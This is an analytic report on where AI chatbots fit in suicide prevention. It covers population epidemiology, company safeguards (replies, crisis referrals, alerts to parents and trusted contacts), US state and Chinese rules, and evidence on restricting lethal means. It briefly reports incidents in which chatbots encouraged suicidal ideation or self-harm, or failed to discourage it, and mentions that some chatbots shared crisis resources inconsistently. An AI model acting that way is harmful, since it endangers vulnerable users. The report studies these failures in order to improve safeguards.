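# Where AI fits in layered suicide prevention: chatbot replies, referral, escalation and measures outside the conversation

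## The layers of suicide prevention and where chatbots meet them

Suicide prevention aims to reduce suicide deaths and attempts and the distress behind them. Governments limit access to lethal means, news editors follow guidance on reporting suicides, and teachers and employers learn to notice people in trouble. Crisis lines (phone, text or chat services with trained staff) respond to people in acute distress, and clinicians treat patients and keep in touch with them afterwards. General-purpose AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are now part of suicide prevention too, although nobody built them for it, because people tell them about suicidal thoughts and they reply. Anyone in the United States who needs support can call or text 988, the national crisis line, and many other countries have their own.

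Many public health researchers hold that the most effective ways to lower national suicide rates are limiting access to lethal means and improving social and economic conditions, neither of which depends on a conversation. But almost all the work that AI companies publish on suicide is about conversations. If the researchers are right, how much effort should go into a chatbot's replies, and how much into steering people to human help, alerting others, or measures that have nothing to do with chatbots?

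### Thoughts, attempts and deaths

The latest global suicide estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) are for 2021, and WHO's *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026* (2026) still uses them. *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a summary by the International Association for Suicide Prevention, gives the estimate as 727,000 deaths, up from 703,000 in 2019. The age-standardised rate fell slightly, from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000 people, so the extra deaths reflect a larger and older world population. Low- and middle-income countries accounted for 73% of the deaths. The study of chatbots matches this distribution poorly because it relies heavily on English-language research and American companies.

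WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests that there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult who dies by suicide. Suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life that range from a passing wish to be dead to a plan with intent, is even more common. In the US government's household survey for 2022, 13.2 million adults (5.2%) reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, and about 1.6 million reported an attempt. That is roughly 5,200 adults with serious thoughts and 600 with an attempt per 100,000, compared with a national suicide rate of 14.2 per 100,000 that year. The comparison is rough because the survey covers adults and the death rate covers all ages, but it implies that more than 300 people had serious thoughts of suicide for each person who died.

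Most people whom clinicians consider at high risk of suicide survive. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four in every hundred high-risk people would die by suicide over the next couple of years. They add that people move towards crisis and back, sometimes within a single conversation, and that someone labelled "low-risk" may act soon afterwards on thoughts they never voiced.

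A service for everyone with suicidal ideation will mostly reach people who would not have died by suicide even without it. It may still be well worth having because their distress is real, but the number of people it helps is a poor measure of how many deaths it prevents.

### Measures for everyone, for groups and for individuals

Public health workers sort preventive measures by who receives them:

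- Universal prevention covers everyone. An example is means restriction: laws, product changes or structures that make a lethal method harder to reach for a whole population.
- Selective prevention is for groups at raised risk, such as debt advice for people who have lost their jobs.
- Indicated prevention is for individuals who already show signs of risk. A clinician might help a patient who is leaving hospital after an attempt to write a safety plan, a short document that sets out warning signs, coping steps, people to contact and ways to keep lethal means at a distance.

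The classic argument for universal measures comes from the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). One of his examples was the possible link between soft drinking water and heart disease. Everyone in Scotland drinks soft water, so a study that compared sick and healthy Scots could never have detected an effect. The pattern appeared only when researchers compared Scotland with other parts of the United Kingdom. By the same reasoning, a factor that affects everyone in a country can raise its suicide rate and still be invisible to a clinician who asks why one patient is in danger and another is not.

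Rose's conclusion for prevention follows mostly from arithmetic. In an invented population of one million, 10,000 people are at high risk, with 200 deaths per 100,000 a year, and the rest are at low risk, with 8 per 100,000. The high-risk group has 20 deaths a year and the low-risk majority about 79. A programme that reaches every high-risk person and cuts their risk by a quarter prevents five deaths a year, while a measure that cuts everybody's risk by only a tenth prevents about ten.

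More generally, suppose the high-risk group accounts for a share *s* of all deaths, and a programme reaches a fraction *c* of that group and lowers the risk of those it reaches by a proportion *h*. The programme prevents *c* × *s* × *h* of all deaths. A universal measure that lowers everyone's risk by a proportion *u* prevents more deaths if *u* is greater than *c* × *s* × *h*, which is 5% in the example.

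The drawback is that hardly anyone can see the benefit. In the example, a low-risk person's risk falls by less than one in 100,000 a year. The philosopher Stephen John observes in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* that policies such as minimum alcohol prices and routine statins may do little for each individual even where the total gain is large. They also impose costs and restrictions on people who were never going to fall ill.

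The formula does not guarantee that universal measures do better than targeted ones. Someone has to find a universal measure that works, and a targeted programme would do better if nearly all deaths came from a small group that services could identify and reach. The formula also leaves out cost. Rose's argument gives a reason to measure *u*, *c*, *s* and *h*, and the answer could differ by country or method.

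Suicide does fit the pattern in one respect. MHPSS Hub's *Whose narrative counts* (2026) notes that social and economic disadvantage raises a person's risk only modestly but is so common that it accounts for a substantial share of deaths, even in wealthy countries with well-resourced psychiatric services. To use invented numbers again, a condition that doubles the risk and affects 30% of people would account for about 23% of deaths, while one that multiplies the risk by twenty but affects 0.5% of people would account for about 9%. Both figures assume that the condition causes the extra deaths, and both are upper limits on what policy could prevent, since no policy completely eliminates poverty or unemployment.

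### What WHO and the *Lancet Public Health* series recommend

WHO's LIVE LIFE guide, which it published for governments in 2021, recommends four measures:

- limit access to the means of suicide;
- work with the media on responsible reporting of suicide;
- foster social and emotional life skills in adolescents;
- identify, assess, manage and follow up, at an early stage, anyone affected by suicidal behaviour.

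Only the last of these depends on contact with a particular person at risk. But none of the four changes anyone's income, housing or debts. In September 2024 *The Lancet Public Health* published six papers on a public health approach to suicide that goes further. The first, *Preventing suicide*, by Pirkis, Dandona and colleagues, argues that the social determinants of suicide are crucial and have had too little attention from policymakers. It calls for a "policy reset" in which national strategies involve the whole of government and tackle those determinants at their source. The University of Melbourne's *New series calls for public health model to address suicide* lists some specific measures, such as reducing poverty, providing housing, eliminating racism and sexism, and regulating industries that increase the risk of suicide.

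National Elf Service's *Suicide prevention* sets out the two reasons behind the series' case: the greatest reductions in suicide are likely to come from measures that cover the whole population, and there will never be enough trained professionals to treat every suicidal person one to one.

The first is partly a forecast. IASP's *Launch Event for Lancet Public Health Series* (2024) describes sizeable reductions in suicide rates as "likely" if governments address upstream factors, which act before a crisis and outside any conversation. Pirkis and colleagues call for better data and more rigorous evaluation. The evidence for means restriction also differs in strength from the evidence for economic support, so upstream measures should not be treated as one intervention with one effect.

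The second reason looks different now that chatbots exist, because a shortage of clinicians does not limit how many people can talk to software. If these conversations prevented deaths even occasionally, they could do so on a scale that one-to-one care never reached. Determining whether they do requires evidence that the *Lancet* argument does not provide.

In the closing paper of the series, *Preventing suicide: a call to action*, Hawton and Pirkis (2024) write that clinical and indicated care is entirely appropriate for people in crisis and should remain a mainstay of national strategies. Their criticism concerns the balance between this care and other prevention measures. The series does not imply that replies to suicidal people are unimportant.

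### Six layers and a chatbot's place in them

A chatbot company can do three separate things when a user shows signs of suicide risk. The reply is what the chatbot writes to the user. Referral means directing the user to human help, such as a crisis line, and leaving them to make contact. Escalation means alerting someone else, such as a reviewer, a parent, a chosen contact or an emergency service. The table lists these alongside six layers of prevention, ordered from the most distant causes to the care of individuals.

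| Layer | Typical measures | Mainly for | Where a chatbot meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and economic conditions | Income support, housing, debt relief | Everyone, and groups at raised risk | Nowhere directly |
| Access to means | Laws, product changes, structures | Everyone | Reply, slightly: it can encourage distance from lethal means |
| Public information | Guidance for the media, life-skills lessons in schools | Everyone | Reply, including a refusal to give harmful details |
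| Finding people at risk | Screening, training for teachers and others | Groups and individuals | Reply, when it asks about suicidal thoughts; automatic detection, which can set off referral or escalation |
| Crisis help | Crisis lines, emergency services | Individuals | Referral and escalation; the reply too, while the person has no other contact |
| Care and follow-up | Treatment, safety plans, calls after discharge | Individuals | Referral to a clinician |

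The chatbot is largely absent from the top two rows, where the *Lancet* authors and Rose's followers expect the largest gains. It fits most naturally in the fourth row. Suicide prevention programmes already train ordinary people as "gatekeepers", who ask about suicidal thoughts, persuade the person to accept help and direct them to it, a routine known as Question, Persuade, Refer. One participant in the consultation behind Saltz and Leibowicz's primer asked whether a chatbot might be a kind of gatekeeper and not an emergency service. On that view, the reply does the asking and persuading, and its value depends heavily on whether the referral leads to help. A kind, accurate reply does only the first part of the job if the person never calls the number it gives, though it may also ease their distress for an evening.

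Escalation goes beyond a gatekeeper's routine and most closely resembles active rescue, in which a crisis line sends police or an ambulance to a person it judges to be in imminent danger, sometimes without that person's consent. According to the primer, some people who have experienced suicidal crises avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. A company that escalates more often could therefore discourage some users from disclosing suicidal thoughts, and its chatbot's replies and referrals depend on those disclosures.

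Companies already build these functions separately. For example, Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes the training that shapes how its chatbot, Claude, replies, and a separate detection system that displays a banner with crisis resources. Work on one function does not automatically improve the others.

National plans have been slower to include chatbots. Erich Mische, who runs the American charity Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, signed the 2024 US National Strategy for Suicide Prevention and later regretted it. In *The US Needs a New Suicide Prevention Plan* (2025), he points out that the strategy never mentions AI and argues that a new version should treat social media and AI as core drivers of suicide risk among young people. His essay is advocacy and doesn't offer enough evidence for this causal claim. But it raises the possibility, missing from the table, that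 a chatbot may add to suicide risk as well as help manage it.

Rose's arithmetic applies to that possibility too. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week. At the global suicide rate, about 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no influence. A 1% rise or fall in their risk would mean about 800 more or fewer deaths a year. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the users differ from the world's population in age and country. Still, an effect too small to notice in any one user could matter a good deal across all of them, so the chatbot's distance from the upstream layers is not enough reason to dismiss the possibility.

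### How many people raise suicide with ChatGPT

The one widely used estimate of how often suicidal thoughts come up in chatbot conversations comes from OpenAI itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, a company post of 27 October 2025, estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the first figure to the 800 million weekly users of the time and got 1.2 million people a week. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) used 900 million users and got 1.35 million. The second total is higher only because it uses a larger number of users, since both apply the same percentage.

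No newer percentage seems to have replaced the 0.15% estimate. OpenAI's February 2026 update doesn't give one, and neither does its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still cites 0.15%. The estimate is now more than a year old, and OpenAI called it an initial analysis that might change materially as its methods and users changed.

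With something this rare, the detection method strongly affects the estimate. OpenAI says its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. If such a system wrongly flagged one in every thousand ordinary users, those errors alone would come to 0.1% of users, two-thirds of the published figure. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. The post gives neither error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the true share is nearer to 0.05% or 0.3%.

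The figure covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a much narrower category than suicidal ideation, in a single week. Comparing it with the 5.2% of American adults who report serious thoughts of suicide over a year therefore does not show that ChatGPT's users are safer than other people. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because some people return week after week. It contains no information on what the chatbot replied, whether the conversation made things better or worse, whether the person sought help, or whether they later attempted suicide or died. A rise in the figure could mean more people in danger, more willingness to confide, or a more sensitive detector.

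The estimate does show that these conversations are numerous. Even if it were three times the true number, several hundred thousand people a week would be raising suicidal plans or intent with one company's product.

### Deaths, distress and chatbot behaviour

The evidence on these layers is measured in different units, with no agreed way to convert between them. Studies of laws and social conditions count deaths per 100,000 people across whole countries over years. Studies of crisis lines and follow-up care often measure distress, suicidal thoughts or further attempts among people already in contact with services. Tests of chatbots score the text of replies against what experts consider appropriate. OpenAI estimates that its updates cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies on self-harm and suicide by 65%. That may be a real improvement, but estimating how many deaths it prevented would require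 knowing how often a poor reply changes what a person goes on to do.

Counting reported harms does not solve the problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show that raw counts depend on how readily people report an incident and how many people use the system, as well as how often use leads to harm. They searched a public database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal ideation or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, both individual deaths, and twelve for 2025, with an assessed total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of that total must come from three composite entries, one of which is based on an OpenAI statement about its number of users. The other nine entries for 2025 were six individual cases and three safety tests.

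Deaths would be the natural common measure, but they are too rare to use in most studies of individuals. Among people with serious suicidal thoughts, at the American ratio given earlier, a trial would need about 130,000 participants in each arm to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in deaths over a year. Few trials of any kind are that large, so the lack of proof that a reply or a referral prevents deaths is weak evidence that it does not.

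## What chatbot companies do and what laws require

Chatbot companies publish a good deal about how their products handle suicide and much less about what they spend on it. Their documents mostly cover chatbot replies and referrals. Escalation is newer. OpenAI began alerting some parents in September 2025, and Meta did the same for its chatbot in July 2026. Lawmakers have also concentrated on detection and referral, and they generally require procedures without asking whether the procedures help anyone.

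### One message, step by step

Saltz and Leibowicz divide a company's safeguards into three layers. The model layer is what developers train the AI model to do, aided by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. The product layer is what the user sees, such as the design of a crisis referral. The policy layer is the set of rules for human moderators and automated reviews, including when to escalate. These layers correspond roughly to reply, referral and escalation.

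The division matters because other businesses build their own apps on these companies' models. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm places automated detection in its own consumer app. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Meta lets developers who use its Llama models decide whether to switch on blocking or crisis banners. A person using a third-party app may therefore get a reply from a well-trained model but no crisis banner.

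Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model, to scan active conversations for moments when crisis resources might be useful, such as when a user mentions having thought about suicide. The classifier also flags fiction centred on suicide, and the company's protocol adds users who want advice on helping somebody else. Many of the people flagged may therefore be in no danger themselves.

Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion and point the user towards a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. It shapes these replies through training that rewards appropriate answers and through a system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation. Companies differ on what else a reply should do. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz found that ChatGPT offered "grounding" exercises, which turn a distressed person's attention to their immediate surroundings,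 while Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. They object that, by clinical standards, cutting someone off with a phone number may be inadequate support and may itself do harm.

According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the crisis banner lists helplines for the user's location from ThroughLine's worldwide directory. It also links to a tool from the nonprofit Koko for writing a safety plan in about five minutes. If the user dismisses the banner, it will not return for about two hours. Anthropic does not send conversations to the helplines or Koko, which protects privacy but means the helpline worker starts without knowing what the person has already said. Clinicians contrast this kind of referral with a warm handoff, in which the first helper connects the person directly to the next one. Participants in Partnership on AI's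 March 2026 workshop considered the warm handoff a largely unsolved design problem.

For most adults, no friend, relative or emergency service hears about the message. The last two steps, human review and a notice to someone else, apply mainly to people who have signed up for them and to teenagers whose parents have. Mistakes at this stage are also more serious than an unnecessary banner, which the user can close, because a company cannot take back a message telling a mother that her son may be suicidal.

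### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

Since May 2026 adults who use ChatGPT have been able to name one person for OpenAI to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, set out the steps:

1. The user nominates another adult in the settings, giving an email address and preferably a phone number.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role and has one week to accept. The feature stays off until they do.
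3. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to approach that person first.
5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or app. It gives the general reason, asks them to check in and links to advice, with no details or transcript of the chat.

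Under this feature, OpenAI sends a conversation to reviewers or notifies the contact only after warning the user. The May announcement described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but the help page refers to suicide, which may be narrower.

The design differs from active rescue mainly in how much the user controls. The user chooses the recipient in advance, the recipient agrees, and either can withdraw later. People who fear police or involuntary hospitalization may find that easier to accept. But the feature can only help users who have someone to name and who set it up on a personal account before a crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz list social isolation among the risk factors for suicide, so some of the people in most danger may be the least able to enrol. OpenAI tells users not to rely on the feature alone for safety, because the contact may not be reachable straight away.

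### Alerts to parents

OpenAI built its alerts for parents first. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how a parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. If automated systems detect possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and contacts the parent if it finds signs of acute distress. The company expected some false alarms but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent.

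By October 2026 the notices were on by default for linked accounts, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. A notice gives the type of concern but includes no part of the conversation. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then tells the parent and the notices stop. The published steps don't include an advance warning for the teenager like the one adults receive under Trusted Contact.

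In August 2026 OpenAI added a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says users are placed in it automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the company's system estimates that they are under 18. Stricter treatment of self-harm, violence and eating disorders then applies without any action by a parent, but escalation through notices to families still depends on linked accounts. Those notices now cover more. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced in July that families would be told about accounts closed over violent threats or acts, and OpenAI added notices about eating disorders in August.

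Meta's alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, in chats with Meta AI. A person then reviews every flagged chat. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent, which is, as written, a lower threshold than OpenAI's "acute distress". The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with its AI* (2026) notes that the alert leaves out the exact message. Meta launched the alerts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada and promised them worldwide by the end of the year. In October, Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, reported that Meta was extending its alerts about repeated searches to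 Facebook.

### How the companies compare

The four companies with the fullest public documentation offer much the same referral and differ most on alerts and age.

| Company and chatbot | Referral | Alerts to someone else | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Local helplines in the conversation | A chosen contact, for adults who enrol; a parent, for linked teenagers | Separate version, assigned by stated or estimated age |
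| Anthropic, Claude | Banner with local helplines and a safety plan tool | None described | Not allowed |
| Google, Gemini | Panel for reaching a crisis line by chat, call or text | None described | Allowed, with extra protections |
| Meta, Meta AI | Helplines, and encouragement to tell a trusted adult | A supervising parent | Allowed, with stricter content settings |

Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about young users but disagree about whether to allow them. Anthropic requires users to be 18 because it considers younger people more likely to be harmed by conversations with chatbots. It asks users to confirm their age, and its classifiers flag anyone who mentions being younger. OpenAI compares keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet until 18. Neither company bases its argument on a comparison of how teenagers fare under the two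 policies. Anthropic's age limit also doesn't protect a 16-year-old who lies about their age or moves to another chatbot.

*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced a "one-touch" panel from Google that appears when Gemini detects a possible crisis and stays available for the rest of the conversation. Two months earlier, Saltz and Leibowicz had described the chatbot as stopping at a redirection, but the panel suggests that it no longer does. The panel makes a crisis line easier to reach, though the user still has to contact it.

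Google also announced funding for help outside the conversation, with $30 million over three years for crisis lines around the world. Its partnership with ReflexAI, which uses simulated conversations to train helpline staff and volunteers, includes $4 million in direct funding. Every chatbot company's safeguards depend on crisis lines, since a referral is of little use if nobody answers. This funding still belongs to the crisis help layer. In these documents, the four companies describe almost nothing that concerns access to lethal means or social conditions. The closest example is Koko's safety plan, which includes a question about how people could make their surroundings safer.

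Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission asked Character.AI and xAI, along with larger companies, how they protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month. xAI's chatbot, Grok, accepts users from the age of 13 and has a children's mode. xAI's policy prohibits Grok from promoting harm to human life, including the user's own, and classes self-harm as a "critical harm", but Saltz and Leibowicz note reports that Grok shared crisis resources inconsistently. In their comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer with no public policy on suicide or self-harm.

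### Do any of them call the emergency services?

In early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy, but that it might refer threats to other people.

There is no clear public sign that this has changed, but two companies have considered it. In September 2025 OpenAI was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* went further, describing the update as enabling notifications to law enforcement as well as parents. On its October 2026 help page, OpenAI lists no such step and tells parents to call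 emergency services themselves if they believe their child faces an immediate threat.

Meta has made the firmer commitment. In July 2026 it was building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. Tech2 reported that the company gave no launch date and no details of how referrals would work. Meta had made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in the previous year over posts on Facebook and Instagram. Escalation may discourage disclosure more in chatbot conversations than on social media, because a post usually has an audience, while people may tell a chatbot things precisely because nobody else is listening.

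### What the laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. It defines them by what they can do, such as meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations, so it may cover some general-purpose chatbots. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish it on their websites. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law does not require anyone to alert a parent, a friend or the police.

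From July 2027 operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, without information that identifies users. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but it does not require operators to report what share of people offered help went on to use it, or what happened to them afterwards. A company that shows its crisis banner too readily would report more referrals than one that shows it only when someone needs it, so state officials would struggle to tell from the count which company was doing better.

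New York's companion law took effect earlier, in November 2025. It too requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general enforces it. An operator can comply without evidence that anyone benefited.

Other states have since followed. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, counts nearly a dozen with laws that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and connect users to crisis resources. Most of these laws also require operators to report aggregate figures on referrals or publish them. The differences lie largely in detection, in the standard for a reply and in who can sue:

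- Oregon's SB 1546 extends detection to a user's "intent" to self-harm, which a company would have to infer from indirect signs.
- Connecticut's SB 5 will require operators to respond according to "clinical best practices and expertise". This concerns the reply more than the referral.
- California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington let private individuals sue, while enforcement elsewhere generally rests with the attorney general.

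None of the state laws that Hanson discusses sets a threshold at which a chatbot must end a conversation. Companies can therefore let their chatbots keep talking, as Saltz and Leibowicz would prefer, but the laws give companies little guidance on the hardest cases.

China's internet regulator proposed a much stronger duty to escalate in its draft rules on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm. The provider would also have had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly, and to collect those contact details when minors and older people registered. For less explicit signs of danger, the draft called for prepared replies that offered comfort and directed the user to professional help. It covered reply, referral and escalation,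 but it too set no test of whether users benefited. Final rules can differ from a draft, so these clauses are better evidence of what the regulator wanted than of what providers must now do.

The human takeover in the Chinese draft is closer to a warm handoff than anything in the American laws. It would need trained staff at all hours, and it gives the user far less control than Trusted Contact, where the user and the contact both agree beforehand. A company that operates in several countries may face one regulator that requires it to call the user's family and another that restricts sharing health information. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists such conflicts among the industry's difficulties, along with mandates that evidence does not support.

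### What "evidence-based" detection could mean

Several state laws require detection by "evidence-based methods", and Hanson argues that operators cannot be sure which methods would qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum knows of no method for predicting an individual's intent to self-harm that is accurate, widely validated and usable at scale outside clinical settings. Researchers have mainly tried two approaches: analysing a person's language with software, and ecological momentary assessment, which asks people to answer short surveys several times a day about how they feel. Both depend on what people choose to disclose, survey participation varies across studies and populations, and researchers do not agree on which signals best predict suicidal behaviour. Repeated surveys also suit chatbots poorly, because a company would have to keep questioning users who came for help with unrelated tasks.

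Hanson cites pilot studies in which language models responded well to people who said they intended to harm themselves, but inconsistently to people who expressed vague or passive thoughts of death. In one test, the chatbot treated such a remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. These misses also distort the figures that companies must report, because referral counts leave out people the system fails to recognise as at risk.

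Better detection would probably require more intrusive data collection. A conclusion that a user may be suicidal is health information under some state laws, including Washington's My Health My Data Act, which restricts what companies can do with it. Training a better detector also takes real clinical conversations. Under US health privacy rules, one way to anonymise them is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, but this can also remove context that the detector needs to learn from. The alternative is to keep more context and have an expert judge the risk of re-identification, but powerful language models increase that risk. If people who use AI for mental health support withhold or withdraw consent, the training data will also lack the people the detector is supposed to recognise.

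A company could satisfy the phrase by describing a careful process. The "Evidence-based Methods" section of Anthropic's protocol cites in-house expertise, outside consultation, established frameworks and industry best practice. These are sensible inputs, but the section gives no error rate for the detector and no results for users. Under a stricter reading, a company could have to provide one or the other. An error rate is more practical, since a company could have clinicians label a sample of conversations and then publish how many true cases the classifier missed and how many of its flags were wrong. Showing that users benefited would mean following them after the conversation, which none of the American laws described here requires.

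Hanson suggests that policymakers consider human reviewers who could catch cases that language models miss, and legal safe harbours for companies trying to balance safety with privacy. Reviewers at OpenAI and Meta currently see a conversation only after software has flagged it, so they can stop a false alarm before it reaches a parent or friend, but they cannot find people the software missed. To find those people, reviewers would have to read a sample of unflagged conversations, nearly all of which come from users who are in no danger and have no reason to expect a stranger to read what they wrote.

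## National studies of access to means and social conditions

Chatbot safeguards depend on detection, so they do nothing for people who give no sign of danger. National measures such as pesticide bans can protect people even when no one has noticed they are at risk. Governments almost never introduce these measures as experiments, so researchers mostly compare suicide rates before and after a change. These comparisons are good evidence that restricting some lethal means prevents deaths, but it is harder to prove that better social conditions would do the same.

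### Why restricting a method can prevent deaths

Many suicidal crises are short. *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, a systematic review, includes one study in which 74% of people acted within four hours of deciding to, and another in which more than half acted within 30 minutes of an argument. *Overview evidence on interventions for population suicide* (2016) argues that keeping lethal means out of reach during a crisis gives the person time to reconsider and others time to intervene. The Sri Lankan figures come from survivors, and people who died may have planned for longer.

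The share of suicide attempts that are fatal ranges from about 4% to about 90% depending on the method, according to a meta-analysis of 34 studies cited in *Shifting Distribution and Lethality Profile of Suicide Methods in Türkiye* (2026). Many people do not switch to another method when one is unavailable. *Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012), a review in *The Lancet*, concludes that those who do switch tend to use less lethal methods.

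If a restriction blocks a method that kills a proportion *f₁* of the people who use it, and a fraction *q* of them switch to methods that kill a proportion *f₂*, the restriction prevents a share 1 − *q* × *f₂*/*f₁* of the deaths. With invented values of *f₁* = 60%, *f₂* = 20% and *q* = 50%, it prevents about 83%, and it would still prevent two-thirds if everyone switched. If the two fatality rates were reversed, the restriction would increase deaths once more than a third of people switched. Restriction therefore makes most sense for methods that are both common and highly lethal. In *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) found the greatest benefit for these methods.

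In Australia, recorded non-fatal suicide attempts nearly doubled between 1994 and 2007, from 16,797 to 32,304 a year, while suicide deaths fell from 2,287 to 1,787, according to *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts Explain the Decline*. The share of attempts that were fatal fell from 12.0% to 5.2%. Better recording of attempts may explain some of that drop, but not the fall in deaths. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* (2010) reports that suicides in Samoa rose after one pesticide arrived and fell after the government banned it, while attempts did not follow the same course.

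### Before-and-after studies and what can bias them

Cox, Owens and colleagues (2013), in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, explain that researchers rarely randomise even local measures because, once several people have died at a site, public concern makes it hard to leave it unprotected for a trial. The next best design compares the site before and after the change, alongside a similar site where nothing changed, but many studies have no such comparison site.

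After one Hong Kong railway operator installed platform doors, suicides at its stations fell from 38 in five years to 7, while those at a second operator's stations went from 13 to 15. This comparison makes a general fall in the city's suicide rate an unlikely explanation, because such a fall should have appeared at both. Removing and replacing a barrier can also provide evidence of its effect. In one New Zealand city, deaths at a site rose from 1.0 a year to 3.2 after the authorities removed a barrier, then fell to none after the authorities installed a better one. But the city's total for that method did not change, so the study is stronger evidence of an effect on deaths at the site than of lives saved overall.

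Several things can make a measure look more effective than it was:

- Authorities often act after an unusually bad run of deaths, and a more ordinary period would probably have followed anyway.
- Suicide rates may already have been falling.
- Other changes may happen at the same time. Before one painkiller left the market, for example, doctors received advice to prescribe alternatives.
- Short follow-up can miss a gradual move to other methods.

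An interrupted time series deals with the second problem by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing it with what happened. Only four of the 62 studies that Lim and colleagues reviewed used this design.

### What Steeg and colleagues found in 20 reviews

The fullest recent survey is *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an umbrella review of 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies from 32 countries. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality, including the one by Cox and colleagues.

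A review received that rating if it had two or more critical weaknesses, usually the lack of a protocol registered in advance and of a list of excluded studies with reasons. Four of the twelve appeared before the main protocol register opened or within two years of its launch. These gaps make selective reporting harder to rule out, but they do not mean that the results are wrong. I worry more about double counting. Ten reviews of barriers and similar measures relied on only 22 primary studies between them, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations.

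A highly rated review of barriers pooled 12 studies and found that deaths at the treated sites fell by about 91% (rate ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27). The sites varied widely and none of the studies was a randomised trial, but a fall this large is hard to explain by bias alone. The absolute numbers are small. In an earlier pooled analysis, sites averaged 5.7 deaths a year before barriers were installed and 0.5 afterwards.

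Pesticide bans have a smaller proportional effect on a much larger number of deaths. In the better studies published since 2017, pesticide suicides fell by 28% to 61% and suicides by all methods fell by 7% to 45%. The second range is more useful because it accounts for people switching to other methods. Weaker rules seem to do less. Lim and colleagues found that bans reduced pesticide suicides more often than licences for buyers did. In another review, of measures that reduced access without a ban, the only adequately powered study found no fall in pesticide self-poisoning.

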